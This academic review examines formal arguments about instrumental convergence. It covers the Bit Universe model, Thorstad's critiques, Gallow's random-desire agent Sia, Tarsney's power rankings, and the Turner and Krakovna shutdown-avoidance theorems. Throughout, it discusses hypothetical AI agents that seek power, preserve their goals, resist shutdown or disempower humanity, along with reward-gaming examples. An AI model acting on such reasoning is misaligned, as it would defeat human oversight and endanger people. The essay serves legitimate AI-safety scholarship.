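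Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a Bit Universe to show how much an agent might take. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. The agent can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. If the region where people live has zero weight and the other regions contain enough 0s, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in the people's region.

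A small example shows the effect of a higher weight. Suppose the people's region has three bits, all 1, and the only other region has three bits, all 0 and each with a weight of 1. Without touching the people's bits, the agent can burn one 0 and use the energy to turn another into a 1, but then it can do nothing more. If it gives each of the people's bits a weight below ½, it does best to burn all three. Between ½ and 1 it does best to burn one, and above 1 it does best to leave them alone.

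This agent spares the region because it happens to want what is already there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent gives a region any weight above zero, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in it. If people needed a mixed pattern with several 0s, even a very high weight wouldn't protect them, because the agent would turn their 0s into 1s or burn them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think real human preferences are like the mixed pattern in being complicated and unrelated to the machine's.

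Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that designers choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large weight. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly, and compares this to his grinding coffee beans every morning. He also rightly points out that the theorems do not support the claim about complicated human preferences. That claim is the exclusion premise again, and the theorems only show what follows if it is true.

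Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to dispute the suggestion that a powerful machine would ignore people because space contains far more energy than Earth. In the model, the machine would spare Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, however much energy was available elsewhere. They estimate the yield at about ten million joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day, plus ten times that amount stored in living matter. Human resistance could increase the resources needed, but the model can represent it only crudely. They acknowledge that the model assumes an agent that can find the best plan, and that it treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

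### How wrong the goal has to be

A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to destroy humanity. Thorstad uses this example to argue that the case for catastrophe requires a much larger error than the word "misalignment" suggests. He describes two errors that might be large enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent counts some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm of disempowering humans.

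Suppose disempowering humanity should count as −1,000. One machine underweights it by assigning it only −10. Another assigns it the full −1,000 but also gains 1 for every paperclip, so a million paperclips would outweigh the loss. Both errors make the inequality in Theorem 3 easier to satisfy, because underweighting lowers Δ and the value of the paperclips raises the total elsewhere.

The green tea example is compatible with the fragility of value, though it seems to contradict it. Suppose people need food, company and novelty in equal measure, and a machine divides a fixed stock of resources among them using its own weights. How much people lose depends on the size of the error in the machine's weights and on whether plenty of one good can make up for a lack of another. In the middle column below, human value is the cube root of the product of the three shares, so plenty of one good can't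 make up for a lack of another. The last column allows some substitution because human value is the sum of the shares' square roots. In both columns, the machine's formula differs from the human one only in its weights.

| Machine's weights for food, company and novelty | Human value achieved, if no good can replace another | Human value achieved, if one can partly replace another |
|---|---|---|
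| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 40% | 82% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0% | 82% |

A slight error in the weights removes almost no value in either case, as Thorstad's example suggests. Leaving out novelty removes all the value in one case and less than a fifth of it in the other. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if real human values include some that nothing else can replace and the machine lacks one of them.

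Even green tea could be dangerous if its value to the machine never levelled off. Extra resources might benefit people less as they got richer, while every additional cup counted as much as the last. With a galaxy's resources, the machine would eventually put nearly everything into tea, and the tea's total value might outweigh the loss of humanity. *On the fragility of values* rules this out for a machine that maximizes U + W, where U captures human values completely and W is an unwanted addition that ranges from 0 to 1. The machine could always choose the world that scores highest on U, so any world it prefers can score at most one unit lower on U. If one unit is a small loss on that scale, people will do well. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has fully spelled them out, but fragile when someone is first trying to define them.

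*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that intelligence stays adaptable in an unpredictable world by balancing many values, through trade-offs, compromises and sometimes chance. On this view, a system with one overriding goal, such as making paperclips, would never get beyond a narrow niche. This casts doubt on the paperclip machine but gives less reason to feel safe, because a machine could balance dozens of values without human welfare being one of them. The minds in Yudkowsky's essay also have many values.

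### Knowing what people value

People usually expect large errors because designers can't write down exactly what they want. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test more drugs. Small versions of the problem already exist. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Agents can also pursue the wrong goal outside training. One that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

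Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that nobody has to reduce morality to a formula for a language model. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered that it wouldn't, because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

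The example weakens Russell's story as a prediction about a machine that follows instructions literally. But it is a model's answer to a hypothetical question, so it provides little evidence about what a machine would do with real power. Bostrom had also allowed for a machine that understands morality but isn't moved by it, because skill at planning doesn't guarantee the motivation to do what is right.

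In his 2024 paper, Thorstad accepts that a superintelligent agent might know that disempowering humanity is wrong and not care, but he says that people who predict this must argue for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to do so in a later exchange, arguing that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones and that existing alignment techniques have an uninspiring record. Goldstein makes this argument even though Thorstad credits him and a co-author with stressing how well language models understand morality.

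### Whether the goal lasts

Omohundro and Bostrom expected a machine to protect its final goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it has now. Olle Häggström describes an exception in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), in which a more powerful machine captures one that wants paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If giving in would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the captured machine's present goal gives it a reason to accept the change. Bostrom lists milder exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping promises so that others will trade with it, or delete a rarely relevant part of its goal to save storage.

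Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the reasoning itself. They argue that by abandoning a goal, an agent doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has. In a slightly simplified version of their example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second, so leaving the wall unfinished doesn't go against anything she wants.

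A critic in the online discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her choice will prevent it. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means you need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because you no longer have the goal by the time the failure occurs. The critic replies that you are already irrational, before any later failure, if you don't take a necessary step towards something you want now.

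The critic has the stronger argument if wanting the wall to be blue means wanting it blue whether or not one still cares tomorrow. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow, or make ten paperclips today, switch to wanting cakes, and make ten cakes tomorrow. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have then, both plans score 20. Another participant pointed out that a machine that judges in this second way would want to switch immediately to very easy goals.

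Southan denied that the argument depends on either kind of machine or predicts that any machine will change its goal. He agreed that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it and can be rational, but he claimed that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation. He also found it plausible that designers will build machines that evaluate the future by their present values, as people tend to do. But a prediction based on that assumption covers fewer possible machines than Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

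The persistence premise can hold whichever side of this debate is right, because it requires only that the goal last, whether or not rationality is the reason. How long the goal must last depends on how fast the machine can act. Russell's cancer machine, for example, does its harm within weeks. To avoid catastrophe, a machine that abandoned its goal in time would also have to adopt one compatible with human survival, and nothing in the timing argument makes that likely.

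## From useful for most goals to pursued by an agent

Both versions of the catastrophe argument need a claim about what machines will do, but Bostrom's thesis starts from what would be useful to them. Thorstad divided the thesis into separate claims in a 2024 working paper, and he kept the division when he revised the argument in 2026:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
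- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some such things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad illustrates the difference between usefulness and pursuit with a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a claim about how far agents would go in pursuing a goal. Thorstad does pursue money, in that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people would find world domination unappealing.

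One possible reply is that a reward function is supposed to include everything an agent cares about. Suppose the stolen money is worth 10 to Thorstad and the harm to others counts as −100. The robbery then scores −90, so it isn't useful for his goals taken together. On this view, an agent with scruples still pursues whatever is useful to it, but its scruples affect what is useful. The example remains a good objection to anyone who predicts behaviour from one goal at a time. Defenders of the catastrophe argument also still have to explain why machines would lack such scruples or have only weak ones.

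An agent may also not pursue something useful because pursuing it has drawbacks. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Some people have suggested to him that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims not to know a machine's desires can't assume its drawbacks are small. This is only partly convincing, because an agent's abilities determine how long a task takes, even if its desires determine how much it minds spending that time.

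### Thorstad's challenges to the theorems

The 2024 paper lists five challenges to theorems about power-seeking. One, the "wise fool problem", is that theorists assume an agent wise enough to overpower humanity but model its mind with tools from simple forms of reinforcement learning, which capture only a small part of human thought. In the 2026 version, Thorstad focuses on the theorems of Turner and colleagues and raises three challenges, which he calls premise shifting, threat durability and motivational inertness.

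Premise shifting is a mismatch between what the theorems support and what the catastrophe argument needs. According to Thorstad, the shutdown results support the claim that an agent whose goals would lead it to disempower humanity will probably resist shutdown. That claim would answer the objection that people could switch such an agent off, but it gives no reason to expect agents to have such goals.

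Thorstad considers two ways to argue for Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. One is that an agent can best keep its options open by taking all the resources it can. But an agent might value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Removing people might even close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The other is that the theorems already show that agents seek POWER. But an agent might want POWER to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

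Thorstad's description of the shutdown result is narrower than necessary. The result covers most reward functions in the model, including harmless ones, so a machine whose only goal was to save whales could also have a reason to stay on. This partly answers the challenge. Reaching Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires the further premise that the machine could avoid shutdown only by disempowering humanity. Thorstad grants that this premise would complete the argument, but the theorems don't establish it.

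Threat durability concerns how easily people could remove the danger. Thorstad imagines replacing Off in the eight-state example with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of the options on the left and right, the theorem that favoured going right over going left now favours Dreamland over both.

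The share of goals for which Dreamland is best depends heavily on how many states it has. With independent uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, Off is best for about 24% of goals in the original example. If an agent can also stay in any Dreamland state, a Dreamland with ten states is best for about 76% of goals, and a Dreamland with a hundred states is best for about 97%.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, people could remove the threat by teaching machines about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states poorly predicts what agents will do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state among many is little evidence that they will avoid it.

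Accepting that agents would enter Dreamland is awkward for both sides, because a machine that preferred counting sheep would go there immediately instead of working, unless people could keep Dreamland closed until they wanted the machine to stop. The more promising reply is that goals usually concern the world outside Dreamland, and two rooms count as different outcomes only if they differ in something the goal is about. If the goal is to have more paperclips, the number of sheep counted makes no difference, so all of Dreamland is a single outcome. This reply preserves the shutdown result for goals about the outside world, much as Turner tried to preserve it in the dispute about a log of past actions. But it assumes something about which goals agents have, and the theorems were meant to assume very little about that.

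Motivational inertness is the most general of the three challenges. The theorems count the ways of reassigning an agent's values that would favour an action, and Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this count about how the agent will behave. His example is an agent whose values are in the first row of this table. The other rows show two of the reassignments.

| | Off | Start | Left passage | L1 | L2 | Right passage | R1 | R2 | Best place to end up |
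|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Off |
| Off and R2 swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | R2 |
| Off and L1 swapped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | L1 |

There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers. Off has the highest long-run average reward in 321 of them, some other destination has a higher one in 1,210, and the remaining 149 are ties. These counts don't affect the agent, which has the values in the first row and shuts itself down.

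The count would matter if the agent could easily have had other values, for example if a slightly different design or training environment would have produced them. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to understand the concern, but he doubts that intelligent agents that can learn values could easily have had different ones. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't believe he could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, the share of arrangements of these values that favour a crime would rise from a half to three quarters, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

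Defenders can say that the theorems are for people who don't know an agent's values, and that someone with no other information might use the share of arrangements as a first estimate. Thorstad also knows a lot about how people acquire their values, while much less is known about how a new kind of machine would. These points are reasonable, but they make the argument depend on how training selects goals. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 suggestion about trained agents addresses this, but Thorstad notes that they offered it as speculation.

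### Drawing desires at random

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine's goals are like a random draw. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with a number for how much it desires each way the world could turn out. The draw meets three conditions. Nobody has reason to expect Sia to desire one outcome more than another. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. Learning how much Sia desires some outcomes gives no information about how much it desires the others.

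Sia chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Gallow asks whether Sia's chance of choosing a particular action from n available actions is greater than 1/n. In his model, each outcome includes a record of what Sia did, so Sia can care about its own actions as well as their results. For example, it might prefer to keep calculating pi rather than stop to turn people into raw material.

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. With three or more available, some can be more likely than others to be the best, but each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, where n is the number of actions. For three actions, that minimum is 25%. Gallow finds three biases.

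The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. He proves this for desires drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several draws, and averages tend to be near the middle. The utility of a guaranteed outcome is a single draw, so it is more often very high or very low. Suppose one action has a guaranteed outcome and two others are 50/50 gambles between two outcomes each. Sia will choose the guaranteed outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%.

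Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. Keeping them lets it get the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If the values it assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times out of three.

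The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes with values drawn from the same distribution, today's prize is the best only one time in ten, so Sia will wait 90% of the time. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that choose a complete plan and stick to it and in agents that predict what they will later want and choose accordingly.

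Gallow doesn't think these biases establish Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Sia might leave *more* to chance by improving its own mind, since it couldn't be sure what it would choose afterwards. A plan to exterminate humanity would also leave a lot to chance, because its success could depend on how people responded. And Sia might find people useful for satisfying its desires, even if they sometimes threatened to change those desires.

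A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. A Sia that commits to a complete plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by playing.

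He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either. The same caution applies to the modest majorities in Turner and colleagues' results.

### Whether Gallow answers the right question

When Gallow posted a draft online, a commenter objected that none of his models included actions like gaining resources or improving technology. The commenter said that instrumental convergence is about putting yourself in a better position for later choices, which a model of one-off choices leaves out. The commenter proposed a world with a million time steps, described by a thousand numbers that an agent can edit, where better technology allows larger edits. Most agents with random goals would then improve their technology early and use it afterwards.

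Gallow replied that he had tried to prove things about every decision, not about one model, and that his later sections extended the results to sequences of choices. Given any two plans, an agent that commits to a plan is equally likely to prefer either. He saw two opposing biases in the commenter's world. More plans might begin by seeking power, which would favour that first step, but those plans might also leave more to chance, which would count against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

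The commenter answered that comparing two complete plans is "a very different question" from asking how the best plan is likely to begin. Suppose one plan starts by acting immediately and nine start by improving technology. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be preferred, but the best of the ten has a 90% chance of starting with technology. The commenter is right, and Gallow's own prize example has the same structure. His result about pairs of plans therefore can't rule out improving technology as a convergent means.

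To remove both of Gallow's biases, the commenter suggested a world without chance in which better technology makes edits ten times larger but doesn't add any actions. If every plan leads to a different outcome and each outcome gets an independent value, as Gallow assumes, neither first step has an advantage, because equally many plans follow each. Larger edits can help if similar worlds get similar values. Suppose small edits lead to ten worlds so alike that they all have the same value under a given goal, while large edits lead to ten worlds with independent values. The best world then requires large edits 10 times out of 11. Under most familiar goals, similar worlds do have similar values, so the independence assumption is a serious limitation of Gallow's model.

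### Tarsney's ranking of options

Tarsney also represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a random draw, but he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He assumes that every reassignment of utilities among outcomes is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. In a choice between two options, a ranking is

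- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other;
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option;
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked option with probability 1.

These must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. The table applies the three terms to his earlier definitions of power and to a fourth definition, which combines relabelling with expansion in every direction.

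| An option gives more power if its lotteries | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Include all of the other option's, and more | Strict |
| Extend beyond the other option's in every direction | Absolute |
| Include all of the other option's after one relabels the outcomes, and more | Weak |
| Extend in every direction beyond the other option's after one relabels the outcomes | Strict |

Tarsney supports some items on Bostrom's list with a simple idea: one option gives an agent at least as much power as another if it makes all the same lotteries available. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it has only one lottery. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. Free information can't reduce an agent's power either, since the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney acknowledges that both arguments involve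 some idealization.

The results also imply that agents may take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 from its present position and 0.8 from a more powerful one, but trying to reach the more powerful position risks an outcome worth 0. It will accept any risk below 25%. Gallow complained that power can be made useful by definition, but the prediction that agents will take risks for power is more informative.

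The main limitation is that power can't rank every pair of options. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options, a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability ⅓. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the others.

| Type of agent | Utilities of the four outcomes | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
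|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ⅓ | ½ |

An agent that likes almost everything wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and an agent that dislikes almost everything wants to bring about the one good outcome. Without knowing which type is more common, nobody can say which option a random agent will probably choose. It follows, as Tarsney proves, that no ranking of all options can be both weakly convergent and strictly convergent wherever it puts one option above another. POWER ranks all states, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

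The problem is less serious for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares only about outcomes can't do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. So if future agents have a good chance of gaining that much power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict their behaviour fairly well, unless the costs are high or they already expect to do very well without it. Instrumental convergence may predict much less if agents have many rivals, none can gain that much power, and trying is dangerous.

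Even absolute power in this sense need not take anything from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all give way to anyone who suggested a different topping. Each could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects agents to be at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way, but he leaves it to future work to specify the conditions.

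### What it means to promote a goal

The debate so far has mostly taken for granted that resources promote many goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what that claim means. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises: an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. A superintelligent agent therefore has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, almost whatever its goals are.

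A natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable. This definition needs a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin considers three possible ones, using the example of a job applicant called Artie.

One baseline is the probability that the goal is achieved if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing should then count as promoting his goal, but it can't raise the probability above the baseline.

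Another baseline is the probability of success if the agent doesn't perform the action. Suppose Artie can guarantee the job by writing to the head of the department or to the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head makes no difference to the probability, so on this baseline it doesn't count as promoting the goal, even though it guarantees success.

The probability just before the action doesn't work as a baseline either. Suppose Artie, now hoping for tenure, is very likely to publish regularly and so has about a 91% chance of getting it. If he publishes only occasionally, his chance is 75%. By this baseline, publishing occasionally counts as working against his goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

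Sharadin solves this by comparing actions directly. Publishing occasionally *rather than never* promotes Artie's goal, but publishing occasionally *rather than regularly* doesn't. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative. In Gallow's example, an agent wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the dairy industry would serve that goal better than doing nothing, but worse than walking to the shop.

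Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival, which is based on how well an action fits a goal, supports Bostrom's argument, and that "we needn't be scared" by such arguments. This conclusion seems too strong. Decision theory already compares each action with its alternatives, as do Turner and colleagues' theorems. Bostrom's defenders could restate the premise as the claim that, in many situations a superintelligence would face, acquiring a great deal of resources is better for most goals than anything else it could do. That claim is harder to support, because it depends on the situation and the other available actions, but Sharadin's account of promotion doesn't make it false.

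### Sources of the disagreement

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney agree that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful, and that a convincing argument for catastrophe needs substantial assumptions about agents' goals. Sharadin objects to an earlier step, Goal Realization. Gallow finds Goal Realization plausible for some items on Bostrom's list but doubts that having more options is always useful, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent someone who has more than they do.

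Much of the apparent disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney over whether power is a convergent instrumental goal comes from how they describe outcomes. In Gallow's model, each outcome includes a record of what the agent did, so two actions never share an outcome and one action's lotteries can't include another's. Tarsney's agents care only about where they end up. His strongest results depend on this, so Gallow can't use them. Tarsney accepts that convergence wouldn't be absolute if some agents were averse to seeking power. But he adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, the agent is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so a tendency to seek power might remain.

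Thorstad would reject that starting point, because designers choose how to train a machine and machines can learn values. Tarsney is answering a different worry when he says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to cause concern. If the 50% comes only from ignorance, learning how training shapes goals could raise or lower it a lot. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random, and Gallow thinks we need careful empirical work to find out what those goals will be.

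## From optimal policies to trained systems, and the lead author's reassessment

Nobody knows how to train a system that follows an optimal policy in anything as complicated as the real world. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner did some of that work himself, but he came to reject several of the assumptions behind it and eventually called both of his main papers on the subject irrelevant counting arguments.

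### Retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that agents choose optimally. They ask only whether changing a parameter of a decision procedure, such as its goal, redirects it to other outcomes. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A when its parameter has the value θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to another set B if one fixed way of rearranging θ, written φ, always reverses a preference for A:

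if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

By the same pairing argument as in the earlier theorems, at least as many values in every orbit then favour B as favour A. If n rearrangements each reverse the preference, and no two of them ever produce the same value, at least n times as many values favour B as favour A. The earlier theorems had left open whether having more such rearrangements guarantees a stronger tendency, and this result shows that it does.

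One of Turner's examples is a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that meet some threshold. Suppose Pac-Man can die immediately, finish with a cherry or finish with an apple. There are six ways to distribute utilities of 10, 5 and 0 among these outcomes.

| Satisficer's threshold | Chance of dying if death is worth 10 | If death is worth 5 | If death is worth 0 | Arrangements favouring death | Arrangements favouring survival |
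|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2 (the other four are ties) |
| 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 6 |

At every threshold, at least twice as many arrangements favour survival as favour death, because there are two ways to survive and one way to die.

The average chance of dying across the six arrangements is ⅓ in every row. The satisficer's choice depends only on utilities, so no outcome has an advantage once each has been assigned every utility in turn. The same is true of a procedure that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility. It survives in four of the six arrangements but scores 0 bits of optimization in all six, because it gets the outcome its utility function ranks last. So the theorem concerns which outcomes a procedure brings about, not attainable value, and it doesn't establish whether those outcomes rank highly under the procedure's goal.

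Some procedures aren't retargetable. A trivial example is a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its parameter. Turner gave the more useful example of imitation, in which a system that learns to copy its demonstrators is biased towards what they did, and no utility function will redirect it.

It also matters whether the parameter redirects the choice of actions or of final outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down a ladder avoids death. A procedure that assigns values to actions will usually choose one of the other four and die. A procedure that assigns values to final outcomes will usually climb down, because most outcomes lie beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first procedure to turning a steering wheel at random and the second to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which, unlike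 random steering, takes skill.

### Training as a decision procedure

Training can count as a decision procedure that takes a reward function as its parameter and produces a trained policy. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy.

Their example is again Montezuma's Revenge, with a reward for each item the player holds at the end. The first room has a key, and a later room has a sword. If training produces a policy that stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values should produce one that leaves to get the sword. But this works only if the training algorithm can find the sword. DQN, an influential algorithm from 2015, wasn't good enough to leave the first room, so no choice of item values could redirect it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration,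 could probably be redirected to places all over the level.

This leads Turner and Tadepalli to speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. They thought the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect only because those agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. On their account, once reinforcement learning became good enough, most settings of the reward function would produce agents that tend to seek power.

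The claim about retargetability is more useful than the one about optimal policies because researchers can test it. They can train agents on many different objectives in a simulated environment and see whether changing the objective redirects the agents' behaviour. If it doesn't, retargetability isn't a reason to expect those agents to seek power.

If it does, one still needs to know which objectives people will choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world. For instance, an agent might have good goals and seek only as much power as those goals require.

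### Objectives that people might actually specify

The counts in these theorems include every rearrangement of an objective. Turner questioned this way of counting in a blog post. Designers usually reward features of a situation, such as a touchdown in football or a solved Rubik's cube. Most rearrangements of such an objective would assign arbitrary reward values to millions of unrelated states and would never be specified by anyone.

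Counting only objectives based on features can make the tendency stronger or weaker. In one of Turner's small environments, an agent can go left to two final states or right to three. If each state has its own reward, his theorem guarantees that going right is best for at least half of the objectives. If the reward instead depends only on the shape drawn on each state, and the left has only triangles while the right has a circle and a star, there are three values to rearrange. Two of them are on the right, so the guarantee rises to two thirds. But if the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, the ratio of objectives that favor survival to those that favor death could fall from 1,000:1 to 1:1.

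Sometimes there is no guarantee. Suppose going left ends at the coordinates (−1, −1), going right ends at (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. Going right is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and going left is best if it is negative. Swapping the weights doesn't change their sum, so it never changes which way is best.

The strategy game StarCraft II gives a more realistic case. Suppose training rewards a system for the resources it holds at the end of a game, with a weight on each resource. The system learns to gather as much as it can of any resource with a positive weight, and to throw its resources away if every weight is negative. Whether it gathers resources therefore depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose.

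Turner replaced the original assumption with a weaker one, which requires that whenever a plausible objective favours the outcome with less power, the relevant swap turns it into another plausible objective. He thought this would usually hold, because people can specify a wide range of objectives. But the count still treats all plausible objectives alike, even those that people are unlikely to choose. For example, a company that wants a system to win at StarCraft could give resources a negative weight, but it almost certainly won't.

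The post changes which goals are counted, so it applies equally to claims about attainable value and claims about what a system brings about.

### Goals that fit the training

Designers choose a training reward, but the system may learn a different goal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to prove a result about the goals a system might learn. They defined the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals and that each is equally likely.

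More than one goal can explain how an agent behaves during training. In the video game CoinRun, designers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level explained its behaviour equally well. When the designers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to places it never saw in training. They assume that it can't get back to any familiar state and that no reward is negative. Shutdown pays its reward once, while a room that the agent can keep revisiting pays again and again. Let v be the number of visits to such a room, discounted so that later visits count for less. Counting only these rewards, the agent gets

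- γ × (reward at shutdown) if it shuts down
- γ × v × (reward in the room) if it goes to the room

Suppose v is greater than 1 and shutting down is best. The reward at shutdown must then be higher than the reward in the room. If the two rewards are swapped, the room has the higher reward and the agent receives it more than once, so shutting down is no longer best. The swapped goal still fits the training because it differs from the original only in states the agent never visited. With n suitable rooms, each allows a separate swap, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that rank one course above the other lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

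More rooms qualify as the discount rate γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.5, a room where the agent can stay forever qualifies only if the agent can reach it in one step. With γ at 0.9, any such room within 22 steps qualifies. If there were nine such rooms, at least 90% of the goals would favour avoiding shutdown.

The proof compares how much value the agent could attain under each goal. If we assume that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal, this comparison predicts its behaviour. The prediction covers a single choice, so it doesn't establish whether the agent later gets what it wants or what happens to people.

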